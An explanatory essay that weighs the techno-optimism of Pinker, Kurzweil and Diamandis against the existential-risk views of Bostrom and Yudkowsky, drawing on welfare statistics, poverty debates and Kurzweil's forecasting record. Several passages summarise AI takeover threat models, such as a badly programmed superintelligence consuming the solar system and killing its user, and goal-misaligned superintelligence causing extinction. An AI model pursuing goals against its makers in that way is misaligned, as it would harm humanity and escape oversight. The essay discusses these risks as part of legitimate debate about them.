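# Does progress outpace danger? The techno-optimist case of Pinker, Kurzweil and Diamandis against the existential-risk case of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

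## What are the two sides claiming?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis argue that technology and modern institutions keep improving human life and can keep technology's dangers in check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, could destroy humanity, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. The mathematician John von Neumann raised a similar worry in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", warning that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them.

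In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) takes up von Neumann's point that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Average welfare can therefore rise while the chance of a final catastrophe also rises, so both camps' main claims can be true.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that average income grows by 2 per cent a year, so that people are about seven times richer after a century. Suppose also that the hazard rate of a final catastrophe (the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet) has climbed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 and stays there. The odds in any one year are still 199 to 1 against disaster, and that year's statistics will almost certainly show further improvement. Over the whole century, however, the chance of disaster is about 39 per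 cent. Technology could also lower the hazard while it raises incomes, and Pinker thinks that in some respects it has. Pinker and Bostrom therefore cannot refute each other just by showing that life has got better or by describing a frightening scenario. They disagree about how large the hazard is and whether people can reduce it.

### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Existential risks are global and terminal. By comparison, car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for the people it strikes, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover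 from it or cope with it.

A decade later, Bostrom (2012) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, so that an existential risk was one that threatened intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" brings a value judgement into the definition. The paper also lists ways to lose the future without dying out, including permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never approaches the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. On this definition, a civilization that gave up advanced technology for good would suffer an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it lived comfortably. Bostrom's central concept therefore contains an argument for progress as well as a warning about it, though readers who would be content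 with such a civilization will reject the part about stagnation.

"Risk" in these papers depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first man-made existential risk because some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to make decisions using the best estimate they have.

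A global catastrophe is different from an existential one, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the phrase for anything that could bring death and destruction on a global scale, including world wars and plagues. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing the two camps. It covers disasters that kill a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in 1984 why the distinction might matter. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit saw a far bigger difference between the two wars, because only the loss of the last 1 per cent also destroys all the history that could have followed.

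Techno-optimism is harder to define. In *Techno-Optimism*, John Danaher uses the term for a range of views which hold that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad. Some techno-optimists are confident about the future and others only hopeful, and an optimist in Danaher's sense can believe that the good prevails today but will be at serious risk tomorrow. In a reply, Peter Königs prefers a weaker definition, under which a techno-optimist need only think that technology makes the world better, whether or not the result is a good world. His definition fits Pinker, Kurzweil and Diamandis more closely, since their evidence concerns improvement. Adding a forecast to it gives the view that technological progress has, on balance, improved human welfare and will probably continue to do so.

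Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work, so a system that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An aligned system can still be dangerous. Nielsen points out that an obedient and extremely powerful AI could do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. It is also not obvious whose intentions should count. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked "Aligned to whose values?" in an interview that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) excerpts.

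### The five figures

Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, assembles long-run statistics on health, wealth, safety and knowledge in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and credits the gains to reason, science and humanism. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he sorts threats by how seriously to take them. He considers climate change and nuclear war real threats that are "nowhere near being solved", though he thinks they can be. Better farming, smaller families and markets, he argues, have already eased fears of mass starvation and resource exhaustion. He compares annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, a date fault that many experts expected to cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000 but that did very little damage. He also thinks talk of doom is itself harmful, because people who believe humanity is finished see no reason to make sacrifices for it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026),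 part of an exchange with the blogger, Pinker still called most AI doom scenarios "preposterous".

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, rests his hopes on the technology that Pinker doubts. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity", a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life as people merge with their machines. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. Each book has a chapter on the perils of these technologies. He sees AI as a continuation of humanity, not a rival. "It did not come from Mars," he told Fortune in November 2026. "We created that."

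Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions for technical breakthroughs, writes with the journalist Steven Kotler. Their *Abundance* (2012) argued that fast-improving technologies could, within a generation, bring goods and services once reserved for the wealthy to everyone who needs them. The sequel, *We Are as Gods* (April 2026), is somewhat darker. Its title comes from Stewart Brand, who wrote in 1968 that people are as gods and might as well get good at it. According to the book's publicity, "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction", but readers can learn to use godlike powers with humility and creativity. This remedy depends mainly on human character, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky look to governments and engineering.

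Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His 2002 paper listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world could end. In its example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the full case. A hostile talk from Idle Words, also titled *Superintelligence* (2016), summarizes the book as arguing that, given a few modest assumptions, runaway growth in machine intelligence is both dangerous and inevitable. Bostrom's more general argument is that people manage car crashes, epidemics and earthquakes by trial and error, which cannot work for an existential catastrophe because there is no second try.

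Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, was making many of these arguments years before Bostrom's 2014 book. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, describes the book as a repackaging of them. With MIRI's president, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares explained to the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the "it" is artificial superintelligence, so the title does not refer to all AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate introduction to which both men contributed, sets out the reasoning. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence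 with the wrong goals would be lethal. It concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build such a system with anything like their present understanding and methods.

### Where the camps cross

On three questions the five do not line up as optimists against pessimists.

| | Is superintelligence a coherent and near prospect? | Would it be good if it went well? | Should development slow down? |
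|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Doubts the concept itself | Rejects the premise, but sees technology as humanity's best hope of survival | Regulate, without a ban |
| Kurzweil | Yes; human-level AI by 2029 | Yes; it expands what humans are | No general halt; narrow limits on particular dangers |
| Diamandis | Yes, broadly with Kurzweil | Yes, if human wisdom keeps up | Puts the stress on wise use, with no call for a slowdown in the publicity for *We Are as Gods* |
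| Bostrom | Coherent, and possibly near | Yes; cures for disease and ageing, and greater safety | Move fast to the capability, then pause briefly before full deployment (2026, counting only people now alive) |
| Yudkowsky | Yes; probably within two decades | Apparently yes, after a very long delay | Yes; a global ban |

Unlike the others, Pinker doubts that superintelligence is a coherent concept. In a passage that Alexander (2026) quotes and disputes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated him in 2022, found that much of their disagreement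 was about whether the concept was coherent. Kurzweil shares Yudkowsky's premise that machines will overtake people, and on a similar timescale. In August 2025 Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If Pinker is right about intelligence, Kurzweil's most ambitious hopes and Yudkowsky's fears are both unfounded.

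The two sides disagree much less about what superintelligence could offer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks forward to cures for all diseases and rejuvenation for the old, benefits that Kurzweil or Diamandis might also list. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, once genetically enhanced researchers have had time to make the transition safe. They disagree with Kurzweil about whether anyone would survive the current approach to building it.

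The pessimists disagree about whether to slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth" under many of the assumptions it tests. Because this favors speed in the early stages, it puts Bostrom nearer to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky on those stages, though the paper deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations, on which much of his earlier case rested. Pinker scorns predictions of doom but does not argue for leaving AI unregulated. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary on the exchange, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and should be regulated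 but not banned.

### Facts, institutions and values

Part of the dispute is about facts. Researchers can measure how far lives have improved, check old warnings against what happened, and test whether AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. They cannot measure the frequency of human extinction, and Bostrom and Pinker agree on this more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that humanity has "no track record of surviving" the new threats. Pinker observes that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability mostly reflects someone's confidence. Bostrom replies, in effect, that a decision-maker has nothing better to go on. Pinker suspects that such estimates are too high, because vivid scenarios feel likely and people who predict disaster seem serious.

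Other disagreements rest on assumptions about how institutions will respond to danger. Pinker is encouraged by the response to the ozone hole, the end of most atmospheric nuclear testing and an 85 per cent cut in nuclear arsenals. Bostrom's 2002 paper also cites the ozone layer, as a standard example of a danger that humanity can endure. The ozone episode supports Pinker much more strongly if future dangers also give governments time to notice and correct them, and the historical record alone can't establish whether they will. Bostrom adds that safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so markets may supply too little.

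The remaining disagreements are about values. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who may or may not come to exist. Two people who agree on the probabilities and on what governments can do could still disagree about which view is right. Whether to delay superintelligence depends on how likely it is to kill everyone, whether governments and companies would use the extra time well, and how to weigh the 170,000 people who die each day in the meantime against generations not yet born.

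## How much has human life improved, and why?

People today are far more likely to survive childhood, escape extreme poverty and learn to read than people were two centuries ago. Most of the early figures for these changes appear in Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016), an essay by the economist Max Roser. The table below takes its recent figures for child deaths from UNICEF's *Child survival* and for poverty from the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The life expectancy figures come from Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* and from *All countries*, in which INED, France's national demographic institute, reproduces UN projections.

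| Measure | Early value | Latest value | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns who die before age five | about 43% in 1800 | 3.7% in 2024 | Our World in Data; UNICEF |
| Life expectancy at birth | 32 years in 1900 | 73.8 years in 2026 (projection) | Our World in Data; INED |
| People in extreme poverty | nearly 80% in 1820 | about 10% in 2026 | Our World in Data; World Bank |
| People over 15 who can read and write | about 10% in 1820 | 87% (2024 revision of the essay) | Our World in Data |

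Life expectancy here means the average number of years newborns would live if that year's death rates held throughout their lives. Deaths in infancy pulled this average down, so a figure of 32 doesn't mean that most adults died in their early thirties.

The two poverty figures use different poverty lines, so they are only roughly comparable. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, applies the World Bank's current line of $3 a day to the period since 1950 and estimates that the share of people below it fell from around 60 per cent to about 10. Few countries surveyed household incomes in 1950, so the early estimates are extrapolations from national economic growth and depend on strong assumptions about how much of that growth reached the poor.

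The evidence on child deaths goes back much further. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) brings together studies of burial sites, early population records and hunter-gatherer societies. Across these societies, about half of children died before the age of around 15. Population growth offers a separate check. If couples have four children on average and all survive to have families, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past usually had more than four, yet the world's population grew by only 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. A large share of those children must have died before they could become parents.

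Deaths from famines and natural disasters have not fallen as smoothly, because a few terrible events account for most of them. Alex de Waal, a famine specialist at Tufts University, has counted roughly 100 million deaths in great famines since 1870, nearly all of them before 1980. The worst famine, in China between 1959 and 1961, killed tens of millions. The usual estimates of deaths from natural disasters fall from about half a million a year in the 1920s to some 40,000 to 50,000 in recent decades, although the world's population has quadrupled. The two counts overlap, since many of the disaster deaths in the 1920s came from droughts that turned into famines. *Enlightenment Wars* (Pinker, 2019) cites a report that disaster deaths reached an all-time low in 2018, but one quiet year is weak evidence because a single earthquake can kill more people than all disasters do in several such years.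 Famines still occur, and in 2025 the UN-backed body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in Gaza and Sudan.

### Pinker's explanation

Pinker describes progress as the result of solving problems, not as a law of history. He expects every solution to create new problems that people must then solve, so some parts of life can get worse while most people's lives get better.

His explanation begins with people using knowledge to improve one another's lives. Wanting to help was not enough without knowledge. Parents in every society tried to save their children, yet for almost two thousand years the most common operation European surgeons performed was bloodletting, which harmed patients. In the second half of the nineteenth century, germ theory gave doctors a reason to wash their hands between dissecting a corpse and delivering a baby, and gave cities a reason to clean up their water.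 It later led to antibiotics and new vaccines.

Knowledge of this kind grows only if people can find out that they are wrong. Bloodletting lasted so long partly because hardly anyone compared the results of different treatments. When the Paris physician Pierre Louis did so in the 1830s, he found that bleeding pneumonia patients early did them little good. Pinker thinks that free institutions help governments discover their mistakes in a similar way. In the Quillette interview *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he says that democracy lets information flow freely, gives leaders feedback about the consequences of their policies, and spreads control among people who keep each other in check. He adds that these advantages are abstract, whereas loyalty to a strong leader comes easily.

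Finally, people keep what they learn. A medical student in 2026 does not have to rediscover that germs cause disease, and a poor country can copy what took a rich one generations to work out. Roser gives the example of family size. As child deaths fell and women gained education and independence, the average number of children per woman in Britain dropped from more than six to fewer than three over 95 years. South Korea made the same change in 18 years and Iran in ten.

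Pinker owes much of this view to the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they know how. Aaronson notes in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* that Pinker opens his book with a version of this maxim and repeats Deutsch's slogan that "problems are solvable". Deutsch also argues that past civilizations died for lack of knowledge, since those destroyed by plague or crop failure would have survived if they had known what later generations knew. It follows that a society that stops learning in order to stay safe remains exposed to every danger it does not yet understand.

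Deutsch's argument works best for dangers that exist whether or not anyone studies them. Antibiotics would have made medieval towns safer, but nobody in 1900 needed protection from hydrogen bombs, because nobody knew how to build one. A lack of scientific knowledge also explains little about why children die today. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and most deaths before the age of 25 have causes that health workers could prevent or treat. Deutsch can reply that knowing how to run a clinic or end a civil war is knowledge too. This reply defends his claim but makes it hard to test, because any failure can then count as missing knowledge.

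### The slowdown since 2015

Progress has slowed a great deal in the past decade. In *Global Progress*, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) compare each country's pace with the usual pace at its stage of development. If countries typically need ten years to cut poverty from 20 to 15 per cent, a country that takes five years scores 2 and one that takes twenty scores 0.5. Using six indicators with records back to 1950, including life expectancy, schooling and poverty, they conclude that the world is developing at its slowest pace in 75 years. Because they compare countries at the same stage of development, the slowdown can't simply mean that countries have used up the easy gains.

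They also examined 20 indicators with shorter records and found that only three are speeding up: university enrolment, mobile phone subscriptions and internet use. Digital technology has spread quickly in a decade when health and poverty improved slowly, which counts against the view that new technology raises welfare by itself.

In 2026, 811 million people live on less than $3 a day, or one person in ten, the same share as in 2019. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor if poverty had kept falling at its 2000 to 2013 pace. Mahler expects the share to rise to around 15 per cent by 2050 if every country stays on its present course.

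The worldwide rate of extreme poverty could rise even if the rate fell in every country, because populations are growing about five times as fast in the poorer countries. For example, if two countries have equal populations, and 40 per cent of people are extremely poor in one and none are in the other, the combined rate is 20 per cent. If the poor country cuts its rate to 36 per cent while its population doubles, and nothing changes in the rich one, the combined rate rises to 24 per cent.

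Child mortality is still falling, but the yearly decline slowed from 3.9 per cent between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5 per cent afterwards. If the earlier pace had continued, about 30 of every 1,000 children would have died before their fifth birthday in 2024, instead of 37. That difference amounts to nearly a million deaths in one year.

The COVID-19 pandemic cut global life expectancy by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, according to UN News' *'The world is failing its health checkup,' says WHO* (2025). This undid nearly a decade of gains. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the number of deaths above the expected level at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, about three times the number that governments attributed to COVID-19. By 2023 women's life expectancy had fully recovered, while the figure for both sexes together was still slightly below its 2019 level.

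Health programmes that depend on foreign aid suffered a different kind of reversal in 2025, when the United States dismantled its main aid agency and other donors made cuts. In December of that year, the Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise by about 200,000 in 2025, the first increase this century. The knowledge of how to make vaccines and bed nets may be permanent, but people benefit from it only while someone pays for these programmes.

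Democracy has also lost ground. In 2019 Pinker could cite reports of a record number of democracies. At the end of 2024, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years.

Pinker wrote in 2019 that populism seemed to have reached a plateau, which looks premature after Donald Trump's return to the White House. He also argued that the forces behind progress had "too much momentum" for a few leaders to reverse overnight. That claim has held up better, since improvement in most of the welfare measures has slowed but the measures have not collapsed. In an interview with McRedmond (2025), *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, he attributed current politics to a society's failure to defend Enlightenment values.

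This answer is consistent with Pinker's theory, because he has always said that the future depends on what people do, but it also limits what the theory can predict. Pinker calls his attitude to climate change conditional optimism, meaning that people can solve the problem if they keep up the efforts that solved earlier ones. Aaronson objects that a useful attitude may still be a false belief. If all the inmates of a prison could escape by acting together, a prisoner who sees that the others have given up would still be right to expect to die there. The statistics show that people have often met Pinker's condition, but the last ten years give some reason to doubt that they will keep meeting it.

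### Does the choice of poverty line create the improvement?

In January 2019 the anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the poverty series in the *Guardian*, after Bill Gates shared a set of Roser's charts. Hickel argued that the World Bank's line, then $1.90 a day, was far too low to live on. At his preferred line of $7.40, the number of poor people had risen since 1981 to about 4.2 billion. He also distrusted the figures for earlier periods, because many peasants had once lived from shared land, forests and livestock with little need for money. Colonial governments took much of this from them, so their cash incomes could rise even as their lives got worse.

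Pinker and Roser reply that the share of people in poverty has fallen wherever one draws the line. Pinker concedes that moving the line shifts the curve up or down, but says it cannot turn a steep improvement into a steep decline. He is right about the share, which fell from 71 to 58 per cent even at $7.40 a day, by Hickel's own figures. The number of people below that line still rose because the world's population grew so fast. The share is the better guide to a newborn's chances in life, while the number shows how much deprivation exists. At the lowest line both have fallen, with the number of extremely poor people dropping from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*.

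Hickel's point that the poverty line is too low has largely held up. The World Bank itself emphasizes that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day and that most of them are one shock away from falling back. Roser notes that 85 per cent of humanity lives on less than $30 a day, roughly where rich countries draw their own poverty lines.

The objection about peasants is harder to settle. Roser's current series, by the historian Michail Moatsos, answers part of it by including the value of food that families grow for themselves, but no price can measure the loss of common land or of freedom. Child deaths provide some evidence against a comfortable past without relying on money. Our World in Data estimates that in every country in 1800, more than one in three newborns died before the age of five. Colonial rule could still have made poor people's lives worse, and a global average is a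 poor way to detect that.

### Harms that the series leave out

Nearly all these series measure only human welfare. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person alive, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds or cages. Cheap meat counts as progress in nutrition statistics, but the animals' suffering does not appear in them. A reader who gives a hen's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a person's could conclude that total suffering has grown. More data on human welfare cannot answer this objection, because the objection depends on whose welfare matters.

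The environmental objection is partly about facts. Pinker accepts that many improvements in human life damaged the planet. *Enlightenment Now* charts one alarming environmental trend, carbon dioxide emissions, and four encouraging ones. Pinker has since said that perhaps he should have added biodiversity and fresh water. In his defence he cites the Environmental Performance Index, on which 178 of 180 countries had improved over about a decade.

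Climate change is especially hard to capture in welfare statistics because the benefits of burning fuel come immediately, while much of the damage comes decades later. Some evidence on adaptation favors Pinker. The World Bank estimates that the share of people at high risk from climate hazards, because they are exposed and lack basic services or social protection, fell from one in three in 2010 to one in six in 2024. Growing wealth can therefore make people less vulnerable to a danger that it also helps create. But the number of people living in exposed areas rose by about 550 million over the same period.

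### Technology or politics?

Hickel and other critics on the left give much of the credit for better lives to labour movements, public health campaigns and the end of colonial rule. ONE Campaign's *Poverty's meteoric rise* makes a similar argument about persistent poverty. It accuses the World Bank of leaving politics and power out of its explanation, and points to unequal trade, corruption and donor governments that break their promises.

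Roser's history of health partly supports both sides. He writes that rising prosperity, better housing and sanitation at first did more than medicine to keep people alive. Sewers are technology, but a city also needs taxes to build them and officials to maintain them.

Comparing countries today shows the role of politics more clearly, because most useful medical knowledge is now available to every government. A child in the country with the highest mortality is still 57 times as likely to die before age five as a child in the country with the lowest. Money explains part of the gap, but 40 low-income and lower-middle-income countries have cut their child mortality rates by at least two-thirds since 1990. Mahler identifies 43 countries not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

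Technology sets the limit on what a society can do for its people, and politics largely determines how close the society comes to that limit. Pinker can accept this because his explanation of progress includes institutions. It is harder to reconcile with a version of techno-optimism in which inventions improve lives wherever they spread.

### What the series measure

Aaronson, who accepts Pinker's facts, imagines a book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its figures might all have been correct. Its author could have admitted that past success guarantees nothing, and then argued that only an absurd run of bad luck across the whole continent could undo the gains.

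The modern series have the same limitation. Reliable worldwide estimates mostly begin around 1950, and no single disaster since then has killed much more than 1 per cent of humanity. The Chinese famine came close. Excess deaths in the COVID-19 years were less than a third of 1 per cent of the world's population, yet they caused the largest fall in life expectancy in recent history. These statistics show how well people have fared within the range of events the world has experienced since 1950, which does not include extinction.

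## Why do Kurzweil and Diamandis expect faster progress to bring abundance?

Most of the gains in Pinker's statistics took generations. Kurzweil and Diamandis think life can improve faster than it did in the past because technological progress is speeding up. Kurzweil offers a theory of why it speeds up, and Diamandis and Kotler describe how this could make goods cheap enough for everyone.

### The law of accelerating returns

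In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Engineers design chips on computers, so faster computers help them design still faster ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up further development. Kurzweil thinks every evolutionary process works this way, including biological evolution, but his best data come from computing.

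Kurzweil's simplest model assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, W, so V = aW. It also assumes that people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so W grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/(ab) units of time. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, and he calls the result double exponential growth.

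The second assumption matters most. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows only in proportion to the square root of computing power, then computing power rises with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings had continued because companies kept hiring more researchers. This fits Kurzweil's point that success attracts resources, but it also means progress depends on those resources continuing to grow.

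Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that by 2024 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. He estimates that the amount doubles about every 16 months. At that pace, a calculation that costs $1,000 today would cost about $5.50 in ten years and 3 cents in twenty.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports slower growth, citing estimates by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that computing per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 or 7.7 years, depending on the type of calculation. The slower rate gives about a 220-fold improvement in 18 years. Their data are older and cover ordinary processors, whereas Kurzweil plots the best value that any machine has achieved. The post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* acknowledges more recent estimates of a doubling every two or three years, but defends Kurzweil's longer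 trend, extending it to a 2023 graphics card.

Kurzweil's own figures are evidence against double exponential growth. In 2001 he wrote that the doubling time had shrunk from three years in the early twentieth century to two years and then to one. If computing per dollar had kept doubling every year from 2005, it would have improved about 260,000-fold by 2023. The 11,200-fold improvement he reports is enormous, but it implies that growth has slowed since 2001.

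### From cheaper computing to the singularity

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, reports that Kurzweil predicts human-level AI for 2029, meaning a machine that can do any task a person can. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. These computers would serve as extra layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and by 2045 they would have multiplied human intelligence millions of times. He calls this the singularity because people cannot foresee what such minds would do, not because change would literally become infinitely fast.

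Kurzweil does not see AI as a rival because he expects people to merge with it. On his timetable, however, machines overtake people in 2029, years before many people could do so. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune, argues that enough changes to a brain may leave a different person in place of the original, so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their own lives.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. He assumed that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second and that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy that capacity and a year's new machines would have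 a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts doesn't see why a billionfold advantage is the right threshold, or why matching the capacity of all human brains wouldn't already transform the world.

This calculation also requires much faster growth than Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023 show. A billionfold improvement takes 30 doublings, which at 16 months each would last 40 years and push the date into the 2070s. Meeting the 2045 date would require computing per dollar to double every five or six months. Larger budgets or better software could make up some of the difference, and Kurzweil can reply that superhuman AI will speed up chip design.

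Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough without software. In 2001 he thought the most promising way to create that software was to scan the human brain and copy its design. Developers instead trained large language models on huge amounts of text, without working out how the brain works. Although he misjudged the most likely method, he was right that researchers would find ways to use much greater computing power.

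### How good is Kurzweil's forecasting record?

Kurzweil attaches dates to his predictions, so other people can check them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes those in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of its five cases. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, also organized two audits of the book. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that in the first, nine volunteers from the online forums LessWrong and Reddit scored 172 predictions about 2009. Their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong.

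Kurzweil had marked himself far more generously, judging in 2010 that 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. A reader commenting on the results of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested some reasons for the gap. Charitable and uncharitable judges will score a vague prediction differently, and judges who misunderstand a prediction will usually mark it wrong, because most random claims about the future are false.

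Kurzweil did worse in the second audit, in which 34 volunteers assessed 105 of his statements about 2019. They judged about half plainly false and only about a quarter true or mostly true. They all rejected his forecasts that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes and that virtual touch would be fully convincing. He did better on privacy, which he expected to remain a political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption. Several of the misses come from one mistake about virtual reality, so the score overstates the number of separate errors.

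Some forecasts failed even though the technology had arrived. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 schools and companies would hold most of their classes and meetings online. They could have done so by then, but they did it only when the pandemic forced them to in 2020. Forecasters can't tell from a trend in computing per dollar which uses people will want.

Kurzweil's most famous forecast, that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, has aged much better. In a 2018 survey that he cites, AI experts expected this around 2060. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and 2029 now looks more plausible than 2060. They still fall short of Kurzweil's standard. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 per cent of the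 real freelance projects in one test. Kurzweil has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that, before the end of 2029, a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text.

### How digital goods become abundant

Diamandis's argument starts with digitization. Diamandis and Kotler define an exponential technology as one that regularly doubles in performance while its price drops. Once engineers can turn a product into computer code, they argue, it benefits from every improvement in computing. Photographers, for example, once had to pay for film and developing, but an extra picture on a phone costs almost nothing. Companies can therefore supply digital products to enormous numbers of people at little extra cost. In Yusof's (2026) interview, *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity*, Diamandis marvels that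 billions of people can use powerful language models for free, and predicts that AI will solve "almost every problem we have".

Diamandis and Kotler add that technologies become more useful when they improve together. Their main example is PRIMA, an implant for people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses sends infrared images to a two-millimetre chip under the retina. The chip converts the light into electrical signals that stimulate the surviving nerve cells. The book describes a trial in which 32 people began with vision of 20/450, much worse than the American threshold for legal blindness, and could afterwards read about five more lines on an eye chart. The book says that all 32 improved, but Frank Holz and colleagues, who published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, found a clinically meaningful improvement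 in 26.

Some of the book's claims about computing confuse total computing power with the amount a dollar buys. Diamandis and Kotler write that the yearly doubling of computing power became tenfold annual growth between 2012 and 2022. At Kurzweil's rate, the computing a dollar buys increases by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. Most of a tenfold increase would therefore have to come from higher spending, which does not make computing cheaper.

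Their measure of wealth has a similar weakness. In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, Kotler and Diamandis calculate that a modern smartphone's functions would have cost about $7.1 million in the 1980s. They conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, if access to capabilities counts as wealth. But hardly anyone in 1985 would have paid millions for these functions, and a family can't exchange them for food or rent. The number of owners is also doubtful, since the same summary gives a figure of only 5.5 billion people online.

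In their 2026 book, Diamandis and Kotler admit that abundance also causes harm. Cheap communication has helped polarize societies, and cheap energy has released carbon dioxide. They argue that human brains evolved to detect threats and save energy in a world of scarcity, so rapid change overwhelms them. Governments and other institutions have not kept up either. Diamandis and Kotler warn that unless people learn to cooperate on a new scale, "abundance will collapse under its own weight". They cite the rapid sharing of data that produced COVID-19 vaccines as an example of such cooperation, but concede that it soon disappeared.

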